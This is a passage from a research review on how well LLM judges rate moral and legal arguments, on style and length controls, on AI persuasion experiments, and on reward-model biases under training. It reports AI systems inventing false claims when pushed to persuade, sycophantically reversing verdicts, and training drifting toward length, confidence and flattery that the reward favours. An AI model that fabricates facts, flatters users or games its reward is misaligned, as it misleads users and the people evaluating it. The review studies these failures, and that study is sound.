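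Judges can therefore notice a bad inference without clues from the style. But most of the subtler edits swapped a number or an operator, which a judge can check by calculating. To check "They would agree, so they have agreed", a judge needs a view about what consent is.

Legal arguments are a closer comparison, since they are also about what ought to happen. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) plants eight kinds of fallacy in advocates' opening statements to see whether simulated justices object. One kind treats two things as equivalent because of a superficial likeness, roughly as the long argument does in claiming that the dead man agreed "as surely as if he had signed a card". But the test examines the justices' questions. It doesn't record which of two arguments a rater prefers or vary how polished they are.

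Tests with moral material do not include planted faults. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) rewords moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum by changing trivial details, the narrator's point of view or the hints about who is to blame. Two reviewers checked 100 rewordings and agreed that all kept the core conflict, which suggests that careful rewording of moral text is feasible. But the study looks at whether a model's verdict changes, and none of the dilemmas contains a deliberately broken argument.

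*MoReBench* (2025) comes nearer to rating arguments, because it scores moral reasoning against lists of criteria. It validated its LLM judges by comparing them with experts on 7,176 decisions about whether a response met a criterion. The best judge, GPT-5, scored 77.46% on a measure that balances false alarms against misses. This estimate is cautious, because it is the judge's lowest score across five categories of response. Even so, the judge made many errors on narrow questions where style should matter least. A reply, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), argues that models weigh moral considerations at least as well as experts do, but that is a different skill from spotting the bad step in someone else's argument.

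When arguments have no planted faults, researchers instead measure how often a judge agrees with people. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, compared an LLM judge's choices with crowd ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted only the pairs where it chose the same argument both times. The judge agreed with the crowd on 78.5% of these, and a larger model on 80.4%. Agreement ranged from about 55% where the crowd was nearly evenly divided to over 90% where it had a strong preference. These figures don't measure how often the crowd and the judge preferred the same bad argument.

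None of these tests involved both planting a flaw in a moral argument and varying how polished the writing was, though psychologists who study fallacies may have run one that did. The percentages measured for scientific ideas and factual answers therefore can't be assumed to hold for ethics, and there are particular reasons to expect them to differ.

One error that style controls don't remove is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on short deductive arguments and found that accuracy was 10.8 points lower on average when logic conflicted with common sense than when they agreed. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 82.0% to 35.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 100% to 98.6%. The strongest models may no longer have this problem on puzzles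 with one right answer, but in ethics people and models favor some conclusions more strongly, and errors are harder to prove.

Emotional language is another source of error. A wrong statement about Schrödinger's cat stirs little emotion, whereas the long argument opens with patients dying on waiting lists. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that emotional framing by AI makes people worse at detecting fallacies. A test built on formatting and length would miss this effect.

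The method for making test pairs also needs to change for moral arguments. In SciStyleBench, the overconfident version of an idea counts as a change of style, and the annotators thought that 92.5% of the overconfident versions they checked had kept the substance. Making a moral argument overconfident would often create the fault being tested for, as when "he would probably have agreed" becomes "he agreed". A test of moral arguments would have to add polish through length, formatting and loaded words instead.

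## What makes an argument persuasive after its style is removed?

Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest mistakes as a judge of philosophical arguments on the Aunt Dahlia critique, a 28-word objection that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Opus 4 gave the critique 0.9 overall. The three experts from Cooper and colleagues who scored it at or near zero overall also gave it full marks for clarity and found nothing superfluous in it.

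### Why the critique fails

Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can entail a moral conclusion. The premises of the Aunt Dahlia argument are that she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. To defend the philosophers' view against this argument, a critic has to find a moral claim hidden in the premises, and should look for it in the second.

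Someone who thinks nobody has moral obligations can accept the first premise, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has one, but not the second, that all her beliefs are true, because he thinks her belief about Bertie is false. The moral commitment therefore comes in with the second premise, which is the point made in the critique that the experts rated highly.

Opus 4's critique correctly described the first premise as a statement about a belief, but still objected that it "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. Such derivations usually do fail by hiding a moral claim in a factual-looking premise. The critique may have looked so good because it identified the right kind of fault, though in the wrong premise.

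Controlling for style would not help here, because both critiques open with the same sentence and neither has any formatting. The sound one is longer, at about 96 words, so subtracting a reward for length would favour the bad one. A neutral rewrite would leave the bad critique almost unchanged. A rubric didn't help either, since Opus 4 was already scoring strength, clarity and correctness separately.

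Cooper's group calls the mistake fairly typical because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some such failures, but switching on a model's built-in reasoning mode made little difference. The researchers measured errors on pairs of critiques of the same position. When a judge ranked a pair in the wrong order, its error was the gap between the two critiques' human scores. GPT-5, the best judge, averaged 0.080, against 0.173 for random scores. These figures probably exaggerate how often judges fail on ordinary arguments, because the researchers deliberately added critiques on which their best judges disagreed. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

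### Five appeals that plain prose leaves in place

The table lists the kinds of appeal that can remain in an argument after someone has made its tone neutral and removed its formatting. The examples are invented, and each could appear in a plainly written argument for presumed consent.

| Appeal | Example |
|---|---|
| Many specific claims | Ten true figures about waiting lists and transplants |
| Selected or false facts | Figures from countries where donations rose after the law changed, and none from the others |
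| A plausible missing step | "Most people would agree if asked, so they have agreed" |
| A familiar conclusion | "We should save lives when we can", to a reader who already thinks this settles the matter |
| A framing that invites a moral intuition | "Imagine that the patient is your daughter" |

These features can also make bad arguments more persuasive, but none of them is always a fault. Specific claims are often good evidence, and an imagined case can show readers something about their own values.

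### Many specific claims

The largest experiments on this appeal measure changes of opinion after a conversation rather than ratings of an argument, and someone can rate an argument highly without changing her mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to LLMs about political issues and marked their agreement with a policy statement on a 0–100 scale before and after. The researchers told the models to persuade and randomly assigned them to one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts and evidence.

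Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation went with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval was very wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

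Answers with more claims are normally longer, so this could have been a preference for long answers. A second set of experiments gives better evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who had a record of persuading others, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

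The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their own conversations. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write short messages at a human pace.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | |
| AI held to a human pace | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
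| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |

The restriction removed the AI's whole lead over the coached debaters. It also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. In a model that included both claims and words, claims were the better predictor.

But the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The claim-counting account also fits the coaching results badly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies they ended up with between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but did no better. People may make up for fewer claims in some other way, or a reply may be more persuasive when it comes from a human.

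The participants also rated their partners. Holding the AI to a human pace lowered ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much people felt they had learned by about 11.8 points out of 100 each, but ratings of how well they felt understood fell by only 6.8 points. Emphatic language didn't explain the AI's advantage over people. The AI used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences left its lead as large as before.

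How much of this appeal remains depends on the control. Length control would remove much of the AI's lead, because its messages were five times as long as the debaters'. A faithful neutral rewrite would keep every claim and probably most of the lead. Vera, the thorough author in the earlier example, was in the same position, except that her reasons were all good.

### False facts and selected facts

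In the 2025 experiments, an LLM with web access checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers' scores. But the most persuasive combinations were less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Under the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

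When told to supply information, GPT-4o made more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones, which these percentages don't show. It made more than 25 claims per conversation, roughly 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims add to persuasion by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its persuasiveness fell by 0.73 points, which could be chance. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points over the ordinary information prompt, so this was a weak test. A more useful check found that the number of inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, and models pressed for more claims seem to invent some of them.

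The results of the 2026 experiments are consistent with this. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

Selection is harder to detect because every statement can be true. Suppose ten facts bear on a policy, five for it and five against. Each favourable fact should double the odds that the policy is good, and each unfavourable fact should halve them. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all ten ends at even odds. If an advocate tells her only the five favourable facts, she ends at odds of 2⁵, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. She is wrong to treat these facts as a fair sample, because an advocate could have found five favourable facts whether or not the policy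 was good. Hearing them should hardly change her odds.

The closest experiment tests one-sided legal arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked 20 model set-ups to decide 15 real cases that had split appeal judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The models first decided each case from the facts and the legal question alone, then decided it again with an unanswered argument for the losing side added. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its decision in 7% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 17% to 19%, DeepSeek's two models in about three quarters, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on in 93%.

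Some of those changes come from instability, since the same models don't always repeat a decision even when they see no argument. But DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B gave their most common answer about nine times in ten when asked repeatedly, so instability can't account for most of the changes. GPT-5.1 wrote all the arguments and was told to keep each to 300 words or fewer, so differences in polish between authors can't explain why some judges changed their decisions and others didn't.

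### A plausible missing step

Readers often fill in missing parts of an argument themselves. Cooper's raters repeatedly had this problem with vague critiques that pointed towards an obvious good objection, and they couldn't always tell whether the critic had made the objection or they had supplied it. LLM-written critiques were especially awkward to judge, because they occasionally made a correct point "by accident", followed by sentences that showed no understanding of it.

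One critic of approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, objected that it still makes voters think strategically. The raters agreed that the point was right but thought the supporting example made the critique more confusing. They disagreed about how much credit the point deserved, with scores for its strength ranging from 0.55 to 0.94.

Generous reading is usually a good habit, and philosophers teach it, but it can mislead a rater when the missing step is the one that fails. A generous reader of the long argument for presumed consent may move from "would agree" to "agreed" without noticing that she has added a principle about what counts as consent, and her score then partly reflects her own addition.

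None of these experiments removed a step from an argument to see whether raters noticed. Cooper's rubric offers some protection, because it gives no credit for complaining that a position "does not justify its claims" without saying which claim and what is wrong with it. The researchers also suggest choosing positions that need longer, more explicit critiques, since raters can easily read a simple point into a few words. This is a reason to be wary of short texts, which length control would favour.

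### A familiar conclusion

The tests of deductive arguments in the previous section are the clearest experimental evidence for the appeal of a believable conclusion. Models did worse when logic and common sense led to different answers. Rewriting an argument in plain words can't remove this effect, because the rewrite has to keep the conclusion.

A judge may also find a familiar kind of objection more convincing than it deserves. Opus 4's remark about a "well-known fallacy" suggests this, though a model's explanation of its score doesn't prove what produced the score.

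Suttle and Lillis tested whether models stick to their own earlier verdicts by showing them their original decision along with the opposing argument. GPT-5.1 became less likely to change its mind, as one would expect, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its mind more often, with the rate rising from 11% to 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this increase to sycophancy, a tendency to give way to the user. The argument itself was unchanged, so a control applied to its text could not have corrected for the difference.

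### A framing that invites a moral intuition

Moral reframing means presenting a position in terms of values the listener already holds. It was one of the eight strategies in the 2025 political experiments, and it did significantly worse than telling the model to be persuasive. The experiments tested arguments about policies, and the result depends partly on how well LLMs of that period carried out the instruction. It gives some reason to doubt that a moral frame is very persuasive by itself, but it doesn't show how raters would treat a moral argument whose central premise is an intuition.

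In one such case from Cooper's dataset, the position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critic replies in four short sentences that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it. Four experts gave the reply overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, and a large gap remained after discussion. They disagreed about whether anyone defending the position would already have taken that right into account. Rewriting the reply would not settle how much weight an appeal to a right should have when the other side has presumably heard it before.

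The 2026 study measured a moral act as well as opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI to supply concrete facts about what donations achieve. They didn't test a version that appealed to duty or pity, so the experiment doesn't show whether facts work better than moral appeals. Participants also rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them, including those on emotion. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, which would be another halo effect.

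### Do judges respond to the reasons or to the advocate?

The legal study also tried to separate an argument's content from the advocate's skill in presenting it. Hard legal cases resemble moral questions in that competent people disagree about them and there is no answer key. In the main experiment, four LLMs acted as advocates, and each judge read one argument for each side, written by different advocates. If the advocate made no difference, each would win half its cases. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of their matchups.

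A better advocate might know better arguments or merely write more convincingly. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of a model argue against each other. One copy received only the facts and the legal question, while the other also received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The table shows how often the copy with the real arguments won.

| Judge | GPT-4o as advocate | GPT-5.1 as advocate |
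|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek (no reasoning mode) | 68.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | 54.4% |

The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, and GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more from the help. We would expect this if judges respond to reasons, but only one of the eight results is statistically significant by itself. Suttle and Lillis calculate a probability of 0.0039 that all eight would come out this way by chance, assuming the match-ups are independent. Each advocate seems to have had only about 100 pairs of arguments. If all four judges read the same pairs, as they did in the main experiment, their verdicts are not independent and the true probability is higher. The summaries may also have helped by making the writing sound more like a lawyer's.

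Suttle and Lillis's second piece of evidence is that, for most judges, advocates made more difference in American cases than in Irish ones. They reason that models know more American law and so can better tell a good American legal argument from a bad one. The difference was statistically significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons. The opposite result would also have been easy to explain, since they had considered that judges who know less about a country's law might be easier to persuade. They conclude that content plays some role but that they can't say how large it is compared with the role of form.

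Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, with both arguments in a pair written for the same side of the same case, and picked the argument in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance, so their choices are a weak check on the LLM judges. Both graduates and the LLM judges rated GPT-5.1 highest, but only the LLM judges rated GPT-4o lowest. The LLM judges therefore seem to respond to something these two readers didn't value, which could be a legal merit the graduates missed or a habit of style.

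Among the LLM judges, the four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. People seem to reward extra claims in general, but LLM judges do not consistently do so. Swapping the order of the two sides changed between 11% and 58% of decisions, depending on the judge. Running every comparison in both orders can reduce this error, but changing the individual texts cannot remove it.

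### Is persuasion by facts good reasoning?

On a favourable reading, people in the political experiments responded as they should, changing their minds after hearing relevant and mostly accurate information. Earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite supports this reading. It found that conversations with AI could lead people to give up conspiracy beliefs and that supplying information was an effective strategy. Five to ten months after the political experiments, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, but 1.9 points of the AI's original 12.9-point effect remained, so that effect was not just politeness towards the researchers.

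The less favourable reading is that listeners count claims instead of weighing them. Hackenburg's group offers three explanations of why more claims persuade more, and the data fit all of them. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A careful reasoner could respond in either of the first two ways, but the third is a shortcut that a writer can exploit by padding the list.

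Listeners treated true and false claims alike, but this is weaker evidence for the shortcut than it seems, because a person can't check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation. If she has some reason to trust the speaker, she can reasonably give every claim a little weight, even though the false ones will then mislead her. She can fairly be blamed for ignoring the speaker's purpose, however, because facts chosen to persuade her deserve less weight than facts chosen to inform her.

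When ratings are meant to measure soundness, it matters little whether the rater was at fault. If she prefers an argument with ten confident falsehoods because she couldn't check them, she has still voted for the worse argument, and controlling for style won't correct that. Fact-checking would catch some of these votes, and showing raters the other side's case would catch some of the votes that result from selective evidence.

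A moral argument needs more than relevant facts. Suppose an editor adds ten true, relevant and neutrally worded figures about transplants to the long argument for presumed consent. The political experiments suggest the revised argument would persuade more people. The figures would strengthen the claim that the policy saves lives, and a rater would be right to give credit for that. But they wouldn't support the step from "he would have agreed" to "he agreed", and a rater impressed by the figures may be less likely to look for that step.

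## Do the controls hold when models are trained on the ratings?

Developers also use ratings to train models, and training changes the answers that a control has to handle. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fit a reward model to people's votes, then adjust a chatbot so that its answers score higher with that model, while a penalty limits how far the chatbot moves from its original behaviour. The chatbot can score higher by reasoning better, or by using more of any other feature that still raises the score.

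### Training on votes made answers longer

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences. When they used votes on general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. By the same comparison, 27% remained for a set of conversations and 53% for technical questions, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

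They also tried rewarding only length, up to a target. On general questions, LLM judges standing in for people preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. Those judges may like long answers too. But the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were even longer than the trained model's, so rewarding length seems to have improved something besides length.

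No remedy worked on all three sets. Penalising length made training fail on two of them. Balancing the votes worked best on technical questions, where the shorter answer was made the preferred one as often as the longer. The trained model then wrote shorter answers than the original, and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. On the conversations, the same balancing hardly changed the reward model's preference for length.

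The simplest correction changes the reward itself:

r′(*x*, *y*) = r(*x*, *y*) − α|*y*|

Here r is the reward for answer *y* to question *x*, |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens, and α is the penalty per token. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, applied this penalty in a method that trains on the votes directly, without a separate reward model. In one of their datasets the preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, yet ordinary training produced answers about twice as long. With the penalty, answers stayed much closer to their original length. Among models whose answers were about equally long, the penalty improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

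*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs whose sum is trained to predict the votes. Training pushes one output to correlate with response length and the other not to, and the developers discard the length output before they train the chatbot. At a given length, chatbots trained this way scored higher than chatbots trained with a simple penalty per token.

A per-token length penalty can do more harm in training than in scoring. In a ranking, it underrates a thorough author such as Vera, but in training it teaches the model to drop any reason that raises the rating by less than α times the reason's length. The terse argument for presumed consent includes the ten-word condition "as long as objecting is easy and everyone knows how". If raters overlook the condition, it adds to the penalty without raising the rating, so a model trained on their votes would learn to leave it out.

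### How pressure moves to features nobody measured

A correction fitted to past answers can also change features it doesn't cover. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) is named for this effect. The paper starts from a known result about training that penalizes a model for straying from its original behavior. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

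Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each standard deviation of extra length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of extra confidence. Suppose also that β is 1 and that both features follow a bell curve in the original model's answers. Training then raises each feature's average by its own reward plus the other feature's reward times the correlation between the two. The table gives the changes, in standard deviations, for two invented models.

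| Original model | Change in length, without → with length control | Change in confidence, without → with length control |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers hedge more (correlation −0.5) | +0.75 → −0.25 | 0 → +0.50 |
| Long answers sound surer (correlation +0.5) | +1.25 → +0.25 | +1.00 → +0.50 |

In the first model, the reward for length also led to more hedges, which cancelled the reward for confidence. Once the reward for length is removed, nothing offsets the reward for confidence, so confidence rises. In the second model, the same correction makes the answers less confident. In both cases, an analyst who checked only past answers would see that the effect of length had disappeared and the effect of confidence was still 0.5.

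Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no test confined to past answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was trained with a penalty per token at three levels, four times each. At the highest level, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy.

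It is less clear that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The rise in confidence was small, and a model that has to be brief may also lose accuracy because it does less working before it answers. The length penalty may have been unnecessary too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the team's. Several of the newer ones already gave long answers lower scores, apparently because their developers had tried to remove a bias towards long answers.

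For moral advice, flattery may matter more than confidence. Lamparth's group looked at 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour replies that tell people they did nothing wrong, but it had no significant effect on flattery in the training experiment.

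The researchers then re-tested a published length correction. Across all questions, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same question, and among those, all four of the newer reward models now preferred shorter answers. Three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction.

They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, including one of their own, and concluded that none reported enough to show that the bias had disappeared rather than shifted elsewhere. They recommend training a model on the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the resulting answers. Arena and length-controlled AlpacaEval score a finished model's new answers, but a style-controlled win rate doesn't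 show whether the model has become more confident or more flattering. Arena had to add tone and emojis to its formula because its original four features didn't cover them.

### Correcting several biases at once

An obvious response is to control for more features. Fein and colleagues measured several biases in their five reward models. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding that phrase to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. To correct this, the researchers found the direction in each network's internal activity that separated hedged from direct copies of an answer, and removed it.

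The method reduced biases related to hedging, length and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It did not work well for flattery or for a preference for particular models' writing styles, which don't seem to correspond to a single direction. Style control is similarly limited, since it can subtract only what someone has measured. Averaging several reward models isn't a full solution either. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) summarises earlier work showing that they often share the same errors.

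*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares a separate correction for each feature on a list that includes length, confidence and flattery. For each new set of answers, it estimates which features influence the scores most and applies the corrections for those features. It learns what each feature looks like from rewrites that change one feature at a time. It sets aside whatever all the rewrites have in common, which deals with accidental changes, the same problem RATE addresses.

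Across five reward models, the combined corrections raised average accuracy on the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%. The researchers then trained two small chatbots with an edited reward model. An independent LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the chatbots' answers as less wordy and less flattering than those of chatbots trained with the unedited model, and about equal in quality.

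That is better evidence than a benchmark of past answers, because it comes from trained models. But wordiness and flattery were among the features the method was designed to correct, so the researchers would also have to check features they hadn't targeted to rule out substitution. The judge could also share some of the reward models' preferences.

### Evidence of fitting to Arena

Developers can also fit a model to a leaderboard without changing the reward, by testing many versions and publishing the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million Arena battles and found that Arena had let some companies test versions privately and withhold the scores. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

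Chance alone can inflate the best of many scores. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. Style control can't remove this error, because the error has nothing to do with style. When the versions differ in style, choosing the highest-scoring version also works like a crude form of training, since it favours whatever voters like, including features that the style control leaves out.

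Singh's group also varied the share of Arena data used to train a model. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of harder questions from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

This shows that training on Arena data raises scores on Arena-like tests, but not why. The model may have learned the style that wins votes, or it may have learned to handle the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, which would be a real improvement for those users. The researchers didn't separate these explanations. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say its experience there prompted the study.

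### A model trained on its own moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the closest test of moral arguments. They trained the same small model that they had tested as a judge against crowd ratings, hoping that rewarding it for good moral arguments would improve its moral judgment.

The researchers began with 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. In each, two duties conflict, and a logic program confirmed that no action could satisfy both duties as encoded. Gemma-4 4B wrote eight answers to each dilemma from each of five assigned standpoints, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. For each standpoint, the same model then judged all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. A pair counted as a tie if the model's choice changed with the order. Training then favoured the answers that won most often.

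The researchers used two controls for style. They instructed the judge to consider the 15 qualities in the taxonomy from Wachsmuth's group, and not to let length or writing style influence it "beyond what each dimension itself requires". This is a broad exception, since the qualities include clarity, arrangement and emotional appeal. They also subtracted 0.3 points from an answer's score for each standard deviation by which its length exceeded the average for its group of eight.

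On its second pass through the dilemmas, the model used "must" and "should" more often, by 1.01 standard deviations. Its answers were also longer, and adjusting for length reduced the increase to 0.26. Words such as "because" and "though" became rarer, and sentences became shorter and simpler. The researchers call the new style decisive but not dogmatic, since "can", "may" and "might" also became more common.

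Among the features that changed, "must" and "should" had the strongest link to reward within each group of answers, so the judge favoured this language despite instructions to look past style. Some of the increase may have been appropriate, because the task called for a clear recommendation. As with organ donation, "must" is also often part of the claim. Rewriting the answers neutrally before judging them would probably not have stopped the increase, because a rewrite that keeps the words showing how strongly a claim is made would keep every "must".

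Within a group of eight answers, the judge on its own favoured longer ones, and the length penalty cancelled that preference almost exactly. Yet the average answer grew from 780 words to 1,078. The penalty compares each answer only with the other seven, so if all eight grow by 300 words, none is penalised for the extra length.

### Steadier verdicts, but no better judgment

The researchers then gave the model three tests that were not part of its training. The first checks whether its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the two options swap places. The second uses posts from people asking for advice and counts how often the model sides with the poster, whichever side of the conflict the poster is on (moral sycophancy). In the third, the model has to pick the correct moral of a fable from five choices. The last column of the table shows results for the untrained model when its prompt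 included four worked examples chosen to discourage these faults.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not comparable |

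Training more than halved the number of verdicts that changed with the order, but the model sided with the narrator about as often as before and scored 3.1 points lower on the fables. The 95% interval for that drop is 1.5 to 4.8 points, so the choice of test fables alone doesn't explain it. Four examples in the prompt, without any training, made the verdicts even steadier than training did, so steadiness seems easy to produce and is weak evidence of good judgment.

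The figures for indirect advice and framing are less reliable because the model scored its own answers. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, agreed on the direction of both changes but was far stricter about framing, judging that the answers accepted the user's framing 54.3% of the time before training and 58.6% after. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes the easiest premise, the one the user supplied.

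### Did the judge lean on rhetoric?

The judge gave an overall verdict, which served as the reward, and separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric and dialectic. Before training, the researchers had reason to worry about rhetoric, because on arguments written by people, the small judge's overall choice matched its rhetoric choice 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for dialectic and 82.4% for logic. Its rhetoric verdicts were also the worst at predicting which argument people preferred.

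On the model's own answers, by contrast, the overall reward had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the dialectic verdicts, 0.68 with logic and 0.53 with rhetoric across 144 groups. By this measure, the judge wasn't mainly rewarding rhetoric, although its rhetoric verdicts favoured answers with simpler sentence structure.

The result depends on the judge's labels measuring the qualities they name. If the judge has a halo effect, the correlation of 0.94 may show only that it uses "dialectic" and "overall" almost interchangeably. The judge could also favour an answer because it sounds decisive and record this as a better resolution of the issue, which falls under dialectic in the taxonomy. To test this, the researchers would have to change the number of "musts" in an answer while keeping its reasons, and see which verdicts changed.

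They draw a narrower conclusion, that testing a judge on arguments by people doesn't show what it will reward in a model's output. Training also changed the judge, because it was the same model. When it made a clear choice between two human arguments, it chose the better-rated one about as often as before. But it left 47.3% of all pairs undecided, up from 33.5%, mostly because its choice changed with the order of the arguments. Its moral verdicts, by contrast, had become steadier.

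### What the ablations add

In the main run, training acted directly only on the model's visible answer, not on its private reasoning. Two ablations each repeated the experiment with one part changed. One let training act directly on the private reasoning too, and the other replaced the dilemmas from novels with invented ones.

The use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation in both ablations, and both made verdicts about as steady as the main run did. Moral sycophancy was 3.7 to 4.6 points higher than in the main run. So neither nineteenth-century prose nor restricting training to the answers explains the main result. In the main run, private reasoning shrank from 392 words to 265 while answers grew. In the ablation where training acted on both, reasoning grew by 47% and answers by only 17%. Training seems to have lengthened whichever parts of the text it acted on.

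Three runs with the same pattern make a fluke less likely, but they all used one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. The published intervals cover differences between dilemmas and test questions, but not variation between repeated training runs. Gemma-4 31B was a much steadier judge of human arguments, so a decisive tone might have raised its ratings less. No run used it or any other fixed judge to supply the reward, so we can't tell whether the problem comes from a model judging itself or from rewarding argument quality in general.

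Every run included both the length penalty and the instruction about style. The experiment shows that the two controls together weren't enough for this model, but they may still have prevented something worse. No person rated the trained model's arguments, so it isn't known whether readers would find them more persuasive than the old ones, or whether they contain more bad inferences.
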